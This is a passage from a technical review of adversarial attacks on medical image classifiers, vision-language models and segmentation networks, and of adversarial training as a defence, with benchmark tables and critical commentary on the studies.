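Studies also differ in how they scale pixel values, how many diagnoses the model has to tell apart, and how common each diagnosis is. Comparisons are therefore safest within a single study.

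### Retinal and skin photographs

The broadest comparison for medical classifiers is the benchmark of Dong and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and revised in 2024. It uses the Messidor photographs, sorted into four grades of retinopathy, and 2,750 photographs of three types of skin lesion from the 2017 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). They also tested easier two-class versions of both tasks. They trained each network for 100 passes through the data, and trained the defended versions on images attacked by PGD with ε up to 8/255.

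The comparison covered PGD-AT (Mądry's method), TRADES, MART and HAT. HAT, or helper-based adversarial training, adds training images that lie beyond the attacked ones and takes their labels from an undefended network. This is meant to stop the decision boundary from moving further than necessary, which should preserve clean accuracy.

The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, both in per cent, for the tasks with three or four classes. Wide-ResNet-28-10 has about three times as many weights as ResNet-18.

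| Training | Messidor, ResNet-18 | Messidor, Wide-ResNet | ISIC, ResNet-18 | ISIC, Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 50.0 → 0.0 | 63.7 → 0.0 | 60.0 → 0.1 | 69.6 → 0.0 |
| PGD-AT | 46.7 → 28.3 | 57.9 → 41.5 | 52.0 → 20.9 | 62.4 → 31.8 |
| TRADES | 44.6 → 12.5 | 58.5 → 42.8 | 52.9 → 12.7 | 63.1 → 32.3 |
| MART | 42.5 → 36.7 | 56.6 → 40.3 | 49.6 → 14.0 | 61.8 → 33.8 |
| HAT | 46.7 → 1.7 | 61.2 → 43.9 | 57.1 → 12.5 | 65.2 → 34.7 |

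Every undefended network failed on almost every attacked image. The best defended network for skin lesions, a Wide-ResNet trained with HAT, lost 4.4 points of accuracy on unaltered images and gained 34.7 points under attack. It classified 65.2% of the unaltered images correctly, and it still classified about half of those correctly under AutoAttack.

The best method depends on the network. On Messidor, HAT scored highest with the Wide-ResNet but lowest with ResNet-18, where its accuracy under AutoAttack was almost zero. The same ResNet-18 scored 11.3% under PGD and 6.3% under Square Attack, so testing with either of those attacks alone would have overstated its robustness. Dong and colleagues concluded that PGD-AT and MART make medical image classifiers more robust than TRADES and HAT do. This holds for most of their ResNet-18 results at 8/255 but not for the Wide-ResNet.

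The differences between methods on the Wide-ResNet are also too small to rank them. The Messidor test set has only 240 photographs, so at an accuracy near 40% the margin of error is about 6 points either way, while the four methods differ by less than 4. MPAdvT, designed for diagnostic models, scored 43.7% on Messidor and 34.0% on ISIC with the same network, so its medical design brought no clear advantage.

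Against weaker attacks, the trained networks kept much more of their accuracy. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 41.3% on Messidor and 43.7% on ISIC, compared with 2.5% and 2.4% for the undefended network.

### Comparison with a constant answer

A model that gives every patient the same diagnosis is immune to attack, because its answer doesn't depend on the image. If it always picks the most common class, its accuracy equals that class's share of the test images. This share is at least 50% with two classes, 33.3% with three and 25% with four, and higher if the classes are unbalanced. This accuracy is a relevant baseline because adversarial training can push a network towards giving the same answer every time, as it did with Mądry's very small digit network.

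On the two-class tasks, none of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks scored above 50% at 8/255. The best scores under AutoAttack were 49.2% on Messidor, with MART, and 35.7% on ISIC, with MPAdvT. At 4/255, three of the five methods scored 52.3% to 52.5% on Messidor, but none exceeded 50% on ISIC. At 2/255, all the networks scored between 52.7% and 57.6%.

On the three-class skin task, the Wide-ResNet's best score at 8/255 was 34.7%, barely above the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Always answering "mole" would be right more than half the time, because most of the ISIC images show ordinary moles. No ResNet-18 reached 50% on this task, even at 2/255.

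On the four-grade Messidor task, the defended Wide-ResNets scored 40.3% to 43.9%, which may be no better than giving every eye the most common grade. That constant answer would score at least 25%, and it would beat all of the networks if 44% of the test eyes shared one grade, which is quite possible in a collection with many healthy eyes.

One of the most stable results in the benchmark came from the MART-trained ResNet-18 for two-class Messidor, which classified 132 of 240 unaltered photographs correctly and 118 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The network could be recognising retinopathy robustly, or it could be giving nearly every photograph the same diagnosis. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, would help to tell these apart, because a network that always gives the same answer scores only 50% on it with two classes, however common each class is.

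The training improved robustness even though the model scored below the constant answer. The attacker could fool the undefended Wide-ResNet on every skin image, while the HAT version resisted the attack on a third of them and remained far more accurate on unaltered images. But a doctor could not rely on its diagnosis of an attacked image.

### Chest X-rays

For chest X-rays, Dong and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 100%, and random or constant scores give 50%. Under attack, the AUC can fall below 50%, because the attacker lowers the scores of sick patients and raises those of healthy ones until the ranking is mostly backwards.

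They sampled 10,000 images from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays labelled for 14 diseases, and trained a ResNet-18 on 8,000 of them. The table gives its AUC in per cent without an attack and after PGD. They did not report results under AutoAttack for this task, so the worst-case AUC may be lower than the table shows.

| Attack budget | Undefended | PGD-AT at 4/255 | PGD-AT at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
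| None | 71.0 | 73.6 | 71.4 |
| 1/255 | 23.3 | 65.9 | 67.1 |
| 2/255 | 15.7 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| 4/255 | 14.0 | 51.7 | 53.1 |
| 8/255 | 11.7 | 30.4 | 35.5 |

At 8/255, the largest budget used in training, adversarial training raised the AUC from 11.7% to 35.5%, a large gain that still left the model ranking patients worse than chance. At 1/255, the trained model kept about four-fifths of its advantage over chance. A hospital would therefore gain a lot from this training if it expected attacks of one or two grey levels, but the model would still be unusable under attacks of eight.

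### CT, mammography, MRI and tissue slides

Cancer images show a similar pattern at smaller perturbation budgets. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites an experiment in which attacks at ε = 0.004 reduced the accuracy of undefended networks from 75.4% to 25.6% for lung nodules on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% for mammograms and from 93.6% to 6.4% for brain MRI. Cancer and non-cancer images were equally common, so giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%.

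In the same experiment, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 42.9 points for CT, 35.7 for mammograms and 73.2 for MRI. Without it, accuracy never fell much below the figures above, so the trained networks must have reached at least about 68%, 59% and 79% at the values of ε where they gained most. The gains shrank as ε grew, and the review concludes that adversarial training "rarely restores baseline performance".

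These budgets may be even smaller than they look. The experimenters rescaled the images so that pixel values had a variance of 1. If ε is measured on the rescaled values, 0.004 is at most half a grey level.

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained networks to tell three subtypes of kidney cancer apart on microscope slides from 897 patients, and tested them on slides from 249 patients from another hospital. They compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. They trained the defended versions on PGD images at ε = 0.0015. The table gives the AUC under PGD, in per cent.

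| Network | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, undefended | 96.0 | 91.9 | 74.9 | 42.9 |
| ResNet, defended | 95.4 | 95.1 | 94.4 | 93.2 |
| Transformer, undefended | 95.8 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 82.7 |
| Transformer, defended | 93.8 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 90.6 |

For the ResNet, adversarial training restored nearly all the lost performance and lowered performance on unaltered slides by 0.6 points. The gain held under AutoAttack, which at ε = 0.0015 changed the undefended ResNet's prediction on 48.7% of a sample of 450 image tiles and the defended ResNet's on 6.9%.

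Subtyping stomach cancer was harder, and the training slides came from only 191 patients. The strongest attack reduced the undefended ResNet's AUC from 78.2% to 0%, so every patient with the subtype scored below every patient without it. The defended ResNet's AUC was 75.4% without an attack and 59.5% under the strongest one.

Both results depend on very small budgets. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0015 is 0.38 of a grey level, about a twentieth of the 8/255 that Dong and colleagues used. Rounding would erase such a change in an 8-bit image file, so an attacker would have to alter the image after the software had opened it. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also showed one doctor attacked versions of three tiles. The doctor began to notice the noise at about ε = 0.19 for the ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer. These thresholds are rough because the test was so small, but they are around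 a hundred times the budget used in training. At ε = 0.1, AutoAttack changed 62% of the defended ResNet's predictions and 55% of the undefended one's, so training at 0.0015 had not protected it against changes that this doctor could barely see, if at all.

In 2022, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommended transformers for pathology because they resist attacks without any special training. The undefended transformer lost much less performance under attack than the undefended ResNet. On kidney cancer, however, the defended ResNet did better than either version of the transformer at every attack budget tested. The later paper *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* notes that most large pathology models now use vision transformers. It adds that attackers can exploit the mechanism linking the patches, which the 2022 attacks were not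 designed to do.

### Network size and design

Mądry and colleagues found that robust training needs a larger network, and Dong and colleagues agree. With HAT under AutoAttack at 8/255, their MobileNetV2 model, a compact network for phones, scored 27.5% on Messidor and 27.3% on ISIC, while the larger Wide-ResNet scored 43.9% and 34.7%.

In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) found a less consistent pattern. They first compared five undefended networks that were all about 97% accurate on unaltered chest X-rays. Under PGD at ε = 1, a simple five-layer network scored 88.4%, while a ResNet-50 scored 0.8%. The five-layer network also did best on skin photographs and on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. They therefore advised hospitals without the means to defend a model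 to choose the smallest one that performs well enough.

The attack budgets range from 0.01 to 10. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 10 exceeds the whole range of pixel values from 0 to 1, so the unit is probably grey levels. The advice on choosing a network is also based only on FGSM and PGD, which both follow the gradient. A black-box test such as Square Attack would have to rule out gradient masking before anyone chose a network for this reason.

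Adversarial training helped networks of every size. At the perturbation budgets (ε) with the largest differences, the defended networks scored higher than their undefended versions by more than 60 percentage points on chest X-rays, 73 on skin photographs and 46 on OCT. The smallest ResNet, with 8 layers, was more robust than the ResNet-50 on chest X-rays (82.1% versus 61.1% at ε = 10) and skin photographs (82.4% versus 74.9% at ε = 1). The ResNet-50 was more robust on OCT (68.0% versus 47.3% at ε = 4).

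Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network with the highest clean accuracy after adversarial training will probably be the most robust. This fits their OCT results and Dong's comparison of the Wide-ResNet with MobileNetV2. It fits their chest X-ray results less well, because the ResNet-50 had the second-highest clean accuracy there but the lowest robust accuracy. Neither study supports choosing a network by size alone.

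Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) make a much stronger claim about design in a newer comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*. They tested five networks on 3,297 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, training with PGD at ε = 2/255 and testing at 4/255. Their version of AutoAttack contained only two attacks, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack, perhaps because the task has two classes. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

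| Network | Undefended, clean | Undefended, AutoAttack (two parts) | Defended, clean | Defended, FGSM | Defended, PGD | Defended, AutoAttack (two parts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.9 | 0.0 | 60.2 | 82.7 | 66.2 | 27.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6 | 0.3 | 70.2 | 85.6 | 64.7 | 47.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 19.9 | 0.2 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0 | 0.0 | 46.5 | 80.8 | 46.1 | 7.4 |
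| ConvNeXt | 87.7 | 12.7 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 78.6 | 73.8 |

Benign lesions appear in 54.6% of the photographs, so a classifier that always answered "benign" would reach about that accuracy. Only ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, did better under attack. Neethunath and colleagues conclude that such hybrid designs are inherently easier to defend and that networks built for speed are exceptionally hard to defend.

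ConvNeXt's result is encouraging, but the other four rows suggest that something went wrong in training or testing. Three of the defended networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, EfficientNet-B2 by 34 points. FGSM is meant to lower accuracy, so a gain this large means the attack failed. The defended ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 also had AUCs below 50% on unaltered images.

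Batch normalisation may partly explain the four networks' poor results. It rescales a network's internal values using averages collected during training, and averages collected from attacked images may not suit unaltered ones. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports that the best results on medical images required separate averages for attacked and unaltered images, although Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that this added no robustness on tissue slides. All four networks use batch normalisation in its standard form, while ConvNeXt normalises each image on its own. The comparison may therefore reflect how normalisation was handled in training more than the merits of each design.

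Neethunath and colleagues instead blame depthwise convolutions, a computational shortcut in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, but ConvNeXt uses them too. In Dong's benchmark, MobileNetV2 kept 23% to 27% accuracy on a harder skin task at twice the attack budget, so its drop to 0.2% is unlikely to be inherent to the design.

The study appeared in the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Science and Applications*, which is not a main venue for machine-learning research, and each result comes from a single training run. ConvNeXt is worth retesting by another group, with the full AutoAttack on a task with at least four classes. The ranking of the other four networks is not reliable enough to choose between them.

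### Vision-language models

The classifiers described so far learn a fixed list of diagnoses. CLIP, a vision-language model, learns from images paired with text. It turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. To diagnose an X-ray, it compares the image with a sentence for each disease and picks the best match. This lets it handle new diseases and datasets without being trained specifically for them, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

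Training CLIP from scratch on attacked images would be very expensive, so researchers fine-tune a pretrained model's image encoder on them instead. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes two such methods. TeCoA trains the model to match each attacked image with the text for its correct class. PMG-FT adds a KL-divergence term that keeps the outputs close to those of the original CLIP. A third method, FARE, uses no labels and trains the model to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the original CLIP gave the unaltered one.

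In their 2024 benchmark, Dong and colleagues applied all three to a CLIP model already trained on radiology images. They used chest X-rays and reports from the MIMIC collection for the additional training, then tested the models on three other collections without further training. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), Dong, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two newer methods, AoS (2025) and their own. Their method arranges classes in a tree, so that "wolf" belongs to "canine" and "canine" to "mammal", and trains the model on attacks against both broad and narrow classes. Where a dataset had no such tree, they asked ChatGPT-4o to propose one and checked it by hand.

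The table gives the AUC in per cent on unaltered images, followed by the AUC after 20 steps of PGD.

| Method | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 67.4 → 52.6 | 85.7 → 68.5 | 60.2 → 48.3 |
| PMG-FT | 69.2 → 53.8 | 85.0 → 68.8 | 61.9 → 49.5 |
| FARE, 2024 figures | 70.2 → 54.1 | 86.6 → 69.4 | 62.7 → 50.5 |
| FARE, 2026 figures | 68.7 → 53.3 | 84.5 → 67.9 | 61.5 → 49.0 |
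| AoS | 71.8 → 57.2 | 88.3 → 71.9 | 64.3 → 53.1 |
| Class tree (two trees) | 73.0 → 57.1 | 87.6 → 72.4 | 63.9 → 56.2 |

In a 2024 study by Dong and colleagues, adversarially trained models under attack ranked patients clearly better than chance on CheXpert. They scored only a few points above the 50% expected by chance on ChestX-ray14, and about 50% on PadChest, which covers 192 diseases including rare ones. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the robustness "generalizes effectively to diverse biomedical databases". The results tables include no CLIP model without adversarial training and give no ε, so they don't show how much robustness the training added.

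The newer methods improve on this somewhat. The class-tree method's AUC under attack is 3 to 6 points above FARE's 2024 figures, and 4 to 7 points above the lower figures the 2026 paper gives for FARE. On PadChest, the class-tree method raised AUC under attack from roughly chance to 56.2%, which is still too low for diagnosis.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues tested a CLIP model that they had trained further on everyday photographs, and they report an undefended baseline for 15 general image collections. PGD at ε = 1/255 reduced the original CLIP's average accuracy from 64.9% to 7.2%. With the class-tree method and one tree, accuracy was 62.1% without an attack and 44.3% under the same attack. Accuracy under attack fell to 9.9% when they raised ε to 4/255 without retraining.

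One of the 15 collections, PCam, is medical and consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue with or without tumour. The original CLIP classified 52.3% of the unaltered patches correctly and 0.1% of the attacked ones. The best version of the class-tree method, with five trees, scored 51.7% and 37.8%. With two classes, always choosing the more common one scores at least 50%, so neither model could detect tumours even in unaltered patches. The gain of almost 38 points under attack therefore has no diagnostic value.

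Newer vision-language models can also answer questions about a scan. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested five of them, including Google's MedGemma, on images with 40 kinds of realistic disturbance. When answering questions without extra training, the medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 54%. The models would probably lose more under a deliberate attack of similar size, because an attacker would choose disturbances that cause errors.

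## Training segmentation models on attacked scans

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attacker can target thousands of outputs instead of a single diagnosis. Adversarial training uses the same loop as for classifiers, but the correct answer is a mask, and the loss combines the errors at all its pixels into one number.

Let pᵢ be the model's probability that pixel i belongs to the lesion, yᵢ the expert's label (1 inside the lesion, 0 outside), and N the number of pixels. Cross-entropy averages the errors of the separate pixels:

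L_CE = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

The Dice loss is one minus the Dice score, with probabilities in place of a finished mask:

L_Dice = 1 − 2Σpᵢyᵢ / (Σpᵢ + Σyᵢ)

The overlap loss is based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them:

L_IoU = 1 − Σpᵢyᵢ / (Σpᵢ + Σyᵢ − Σpᵢyᵢ)

Suppose an expert outlines a lesion of 100 pixels in an image of 10,000. The model also marks 100 pixels, and 90 of them lie inside the expert's outline. The Dice score is 2 × 90 / (100 + 100) = 0.90, and the IoU is 90/110 = 0.82. An attack then makes the model miss 40 of those 90 pixels and mark 40 more healthy ones instead. Dice falls to 2 × 50 / 200 = 0.50 and IoU to 50/150 = 0.33. The share of correctly labelled pixels falls only from 99.8% to 99.0%, because most of the image is healthy skin that the model still labels correctly.

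The attacker has one perturbation δ for the whole image. Each output pixel depends on a wide neighbourhood of input pixels, so changing one input pixel affects many output pixels, and PGD follows the sum of these effects. Some of these effects cancel, since a change that flips one output pixel may push its neighbour back towards the correct label.

Attacks can also change the predicted class of some pixels more easily than others. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that, on everyday photographs, attacking only the pixels a network classified with complete confidence had almost no effect. The vulnerable pixels had lower confidence, and many lay near the edges of objects.

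### Which loss the attacker raises

The attacker can choose any loss, including one the developer did not train with. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the predicted probability of a pixel's correct class approaches zero. For a pixel inside the lesion, the loss is 0.69 when the predicted lesion probability is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, although both may produce the same wrong mask. An attacker who raises cross-entropy can therefore waste much of the perturbation budget on pixels the model already misclassifies.

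The Dice loss limits how much any single pixel can add to the loss. Suppose the current Dice score is D, and S is the sum of the predicted probabilities and the true labels, Σpᵢ + Σyᵢ. Lowering the probability of a lesion pixel by a small amount reduces D by (2 − D)/S times that amount, and raising the probability of a healthy pixel reduces it by D/S times that amount. At D = 0.9, these factors are 1.1/S and 0.9/S, so the two changes have similar effects. At D = 0.2, they are 1.8/S and 0.2/S, so the attacker gains nine times as much from the same small change by erasing what is left of the lesion.

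Dong and colleagues compared the three losses on an undefended U-Net, a widely used medical segmentation network that condenses an image and then expands it into a mask. They used the 2,750 ISIC skin photographs and 2,750 chest X-rays with lung outlines from a COVID-19 collection. On unaltered skin photographs, the U-Net had a Dice score of 0.883. PGD at ε = 1/255 reduced it to 0.680 with cross-entropy and 0.663 with the Dice loss. At 8/255, the scores were 0.255 and 0.140. The Dice loss made the attack stronger, and its advantage grew as more pixels flipped, as expected from the argument about wasted budget.

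The results for the overlap loss are less reliable. At 8/255 on skin, Dong and colleagues report a mean IoU of 0.073 and a mean Dice of 0.193, but if both scores cover the same region, the mean Dice can be at most 0.136 with that IoU.

Transfer attacks from SegNet, another segmentation network, did much less damage. At 8/255, attacks using the Dice loss lowered the Dice score only to 0.804 on skin and 0.931 on lungs, while those using cross-entropy lowered it to 0.780 and 0.856. Cross-entropy produced the stronger attacks here, so a tester who wants the strongest attack has to choose the loss based on what the attacker knows.

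### Results for skin lesions and lungs

Dong and colleagues then trained the U-Net on images attacked by PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives Dice scores under PGD attacks using the Dice loss, which lowered the undefended network's Dice score more than the other two losses did.

| ε | Skin, undefended | Skin, adversarially trained | Lungs, undefended | Lungs, adversarially trained |
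|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| 1/255 | 0.663 | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.981 |
| 2/255 | 0.450 | 0.838 | 0.610 | 0.958 |
| 4/255 | 0.243 | 0.803 | 0.391 | 0.932 |
| 8/255 | 0.140 | 0.694 | 0.246 | 0.860 |

These gains are larger than any the same benchmark found for classifiers. At 4/255, the trained network outlined lesions with a Dice score of 0.803, only 0.080 below the undefended network on unaltered photographs. Both undefended networks were accurate enough to be useful, unlike the weak retinal classifiers in the benchmark.

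An average Dice score can hide complete failures. A mean of 0.694 could come from outlines that are all somewhat wrong, or from good outlines for most patients and none for the rest, and the difference would matter to a surgeon.

The attack was plain PGD with 20 steps, which may overstate the trained network's robustness. Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021), in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, compared PGD with Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version in AutoAttack, on undefended networks for ten segmentation tasks. The area under the curve of Dice against ε was 0.48 with PGD and 0.30 with Auto-PGD. The gap may differ for a defended network, but Dong's figures are upper limits on its robustness until someone repeats the test with a stronger attack.

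Earlier results were less consistent. *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) reported that adversarial training made 3D networks much more robust. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019) studied brain tumour scans and found that FGSM and its multi-step versions lowered Dice by up to 65%. In that study, distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, defended better than adversarial training. Gradient masking could explain this result, because distillation can leave a network with very small gradients and every attack in the comparison followed the gradient.

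### Why the clean cost looks small

Adversarial training lowered the U-Net's Dice score by 0.016 on unaltered skin photographs and by 0.007 on lung images. The accuracy of Dong's ResNet-18, which classifies three types of skin lesion, fell from 60.0% to 52.0%. The two scales differ, however, because a classification is either right or wrong, while a slightly inaccurate outline still gets most of the Dice score.

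The comparison also changes if we measure the relative increase in error, which was largest for lung segmentation. The U-Net's shortfall from a perfect Dice score rose by 58% on lungs, from 0.012 to 0.019, and by 14% on skin, from 0.117 to 0.133. The skin classifier's error rate rose by 20%. The lung Dice score of 0.981 is still excellent.

Large shapes also make the loss of accuracy look smaller. If a model outlines a square structure 200 pixels wide but draws every side one pixel too far in, the Dice score is 0.990. The same error on a structure 20 pixels wide gives 0.895. Lungs fill much of a chest X-ray, and most of the ISIC photographs show one lesion near the centre, so blurrier edges lower the Dice score only slightly.

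Lungs also have nearly the same shape and position in every patient. A network could draw a typical pair of lungs using little of the image, and an attacker could do little to change that part of its output. Dong and colleagues did not test a fixed average lung outline, so their results don't show how much of the 0.860 under attack comes from this regularity.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images more when the segmentation task is harder. Song and colleagues trained DeepLabv3, a segmentation network, on everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, using seven steps of PGD at 8/255. Its mean IoU on unaltered photographs fell from 76.2% to 65.8%, while Dong's U-Net lost 1.5 points of IoU on skin images. Under a 20-step PGD attack, adversarial training raised DeepLabv3's IoU from 5.5% to 25.1%, a much smaller gain than on skin or lung images. Daza and colleagues also found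 that robustness improved most for large structures, such as the liver, and clearly bounded ones, such as the heart's left atrium.

Large, easily segmented shapes probably explain much of the small loss in accuracy on clean scans, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. A direct test would be to train one network on large and small structures in the same scans.

### A separate budget for each image

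Fixed-budget training lowered clean accuracy far more on MRI. In *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs*, Ma and Liang (2022) trained nnU-Net, a U-Net that configures itself for each dataset, on scans of the heart, hippocampus and prostate. They attributed the loss to using the same ε for every image, since a change that is harmless in one scan may destroy the information in another.

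Their 2022 method gives each training image its own limit on how much the attack can change it. It builds on their earlier *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), which gradually widened the safe zone, or margin, around each image.

1. Train a network normally and record its average loss on the unaltered training images. This average becomes the threshold ξ.
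2. Start a new network and give every image the same small budget, Δ.
3. In each pass, attack the image with PGD at its current budget, then update the weights using the average of the losses on the unaltered and attacked versions.
4. If the loss on the attacked version is below ξ, raise that image's budget by Δ.
5. Otherwise, set the budget to the average of its old value and the size of the change PGD actually made.

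For the heart, Δ was 5, measured by the ℓ2 norm. If an image's loss under attack stays below ξ twice, its budget rises from 5 to 10 and then to 15. If the loss then exceeds ξ after a change of size 13, the next budget is 14. Step 5 lowers the budget only when PGD stops before reaching the limit.

Ma and Liang tested the networks with 100 steps of PGD. Each pair of numbers in the table is the average Dice score without an attack, then under the strongest attack. The fixed-budget networks were trained at the same ε as the attack.

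| Structure, attack budget (ℓ2) | Undefended | Fixed budget | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, ε = 15 | 0.795 → 0.017 | 0.719 → 0.519 | 0.915 → 0.659 |
| Hippocampus, ε = 10 | 0.759 → 0.002 | 0.718 → 0.471 | 0.785 → 0.558 |
| Prostate, ε = 40 | 0.742 → 0.046 | 0.615 → 0.309 | 0.834 → 0.653 |

The adaptive method outperformed fixed-budget training in every comparison, and it outperformed the undefended network on unaltered scans. On the heart scans, each training round took 480 seconds, compared with 476 for fixed-budget training and 31 for ordinary training. Ma and Liang conclude that segmentation models can be made robust without losing accuracy.

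The evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. The test sets contained three hearts and five prostates. The scoring also gives every 2D slice equal weight, so a slice at the edge of the heart with few target pixels counts as much as one through the middle. When Ma and Liang pooled all pixels, the undefended heart network scored 0.92 rather than 0.795. Much of the adaptive network's advantage on unaltered scans could therefore come from a few nearly empty slices. Pooled scores for the defended networks would help test this, but Ma and Liang report them only for the undefended ones.

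Too few training rounds may also have worsened the fixed-budget networks' results. Ma and Liang argue that 50 to 100 rounds were enough because the undefended networks matched published results, but adversarial training often takes longer to converge than standard training.

Their own experiment on landmark detection shows that adaptive training gives up a little accuracy on clean images for much better accuracy under attack. They trained a network to find 19 anatomical points on X-rays of the head and tested it on 100 images. Without an attack, the average error was 1.62 mm for the undefended network and 1.77 mm for the adaptive one. PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 2 raised these errors to 32.8 mm and 2.42 mm. Training with a fixed budget of 1 did nearly as well as the adaptive method, with an error of 1.81 mm without an attack and 2.46 mm under attack. The adaptive method is a promising way to avoid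 choosing ε by trial and error, and it is worth testing on more patients.

### Cheaper training for 3D scans

PGD training is especially expensive for CT and MRI volumes, because a network that processes blocks of 3D data already needs a lot of memory and time. Daza and colleagues used a shortcut called "Free" adversarial training. Ordinary PGD training uses the gradient from each attack step only to change the pixels. Free training also uses it to update the weights:

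1. Compute the loss on the current altered scan, with one forward and one backward pass.
2. Use the gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss falls.
3. Use the same gradient to change the scan so that the loss rises, within ε.
4. Repeat with the same scan, keeping the change made so far.

Daza and colleagues set ε to 8/255 and repeated each scan five times. Free training updates the weights on each of the five passes through the network, whereas five steps of PGD followed by a weight update would need six passes for one update. If the developer also cuts the number of rounds to a fifth, Free training takes about as long as ordinary training. However, the attack is less exact because the weights change between its steps.

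Daza and colleagues applied free training to ROG, their own compact network with 2.6 million weights, and tested it on the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of ten tasks with 2,633 CT and MRI volumes. They trained on 80% of the volumes and attacked the rest at budgets from 5/255 to 16/255. Free training generally improved robustness, and in most tasks it reduced performance on unaltered scans only slightly. They present these results as curves and do not report an average gain.

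They also had to adapt AutoAttack, which requires a rule for when an attack has succeeded. An outline can be wrong by degrees, unlike a classifier's label, so they counted an attack as successful if it pushed the Dice score below half the network's average on unaltered scans for that task. Both versions of Auto-PGD worked well under this rule. The fast adaptive boundary attack found no adversarial examples, perhaps because it assumes a single decision boundary near the image. Square Attack worked but took much longer, since it had to search through cubes in three dimensions.

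ROG's outlines stayed almost intact on liver scans attacked with Auto-PGD at 8/255, while nnU-Net's broke into fragments and missed the tumour completely. This comparison favours ROG, because nnU-Net had no adversarial training. Without an attack, ROG, the smaller network, was less accurate, with an average Dice score of 0.69 on the official test scans compared with 0.75 for nnU-Net.

Daza and colleagues rescaled each scan by its standard deviation before training. If they attacked the rescaled values, an attack of size 8/255 changes each value by at most 0.03 of a standard deviation, which is well below 3% of the intensity range. Even so, their design is the most practical of the four medical designs for a hospital with one or two graphics cards, provided the developer tests the finished network with a full-strength attack.

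### Attacking the frequencies of a scan

PGD changes the values of individual pixels, or voxels in a 3D scan. In *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023) instead altered the frequency patterns that make up the scan. Their attack resembles JPEG compression with settings chosen to make the model segment the scan incorrectly.

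1. Cut the scan into cubes of 32 by 32 by 32 voxels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform to each cube, which rewrites it as a sum of smooth and rapidly varying waves, each with a coefficient for its strength.
3. Divide each coefficient by a whole number q, round the result, and multiply by q again.
4. Turn the coefficients back into voxels and run the segmentation network.
5. Raise or lower each q by 1, whichever increases the Dice loss while keeping the scan similar to the original, and repeat.

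With q = 20, a coefficient of 47 is divided by 20 to give 2.35, rounded to 2, and multiplied by 20 to give 40. A coefficient of 9 becomes 0.45, which rounds to 0, so that wave disappears from the scan. A maximum q replaces ε and limits how much detail the attack can remove.

The training loss is the sum of the Dice loss on the original scan, the Dice loss on the attacked scan, and a consistency term. The consistency term is the sum of the absolute differences between the cosine transforms of the network's two outputs, so it penalises the network when the attack changes the frequency content of its output.

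Hanif and colleagues tested two networks that combine convolutions with transformers, UNETR and the newer UNETR++. They trained the networks on 18 abdominal CT scans from the Synapse collection and tested them on 12. The table gives mean Dice scores over all organs and the background. PGD could change intensities by at most 4 grey levels out of 255, and the frequency attack used a maximum q of 20.

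| Network and training | No attack | PGD | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNETR, undefended | 0.743 | 0.627 | 0.322 |
| UNETR, trained on PGD | 0.735 | 0.655 | 0.425 |
| UNETR, trained on frequency attack | 0.757 | 0.659 | 0.663 |
| UNETR++, undefended | 0.847 | 0.775 | 0.453 |
| UNETR++, trained on PGD | 0.754 | 0.678 | 0.382 |
| UNETR++, trained on frequency attack | 0.827 | 0.706 | 0.782 |

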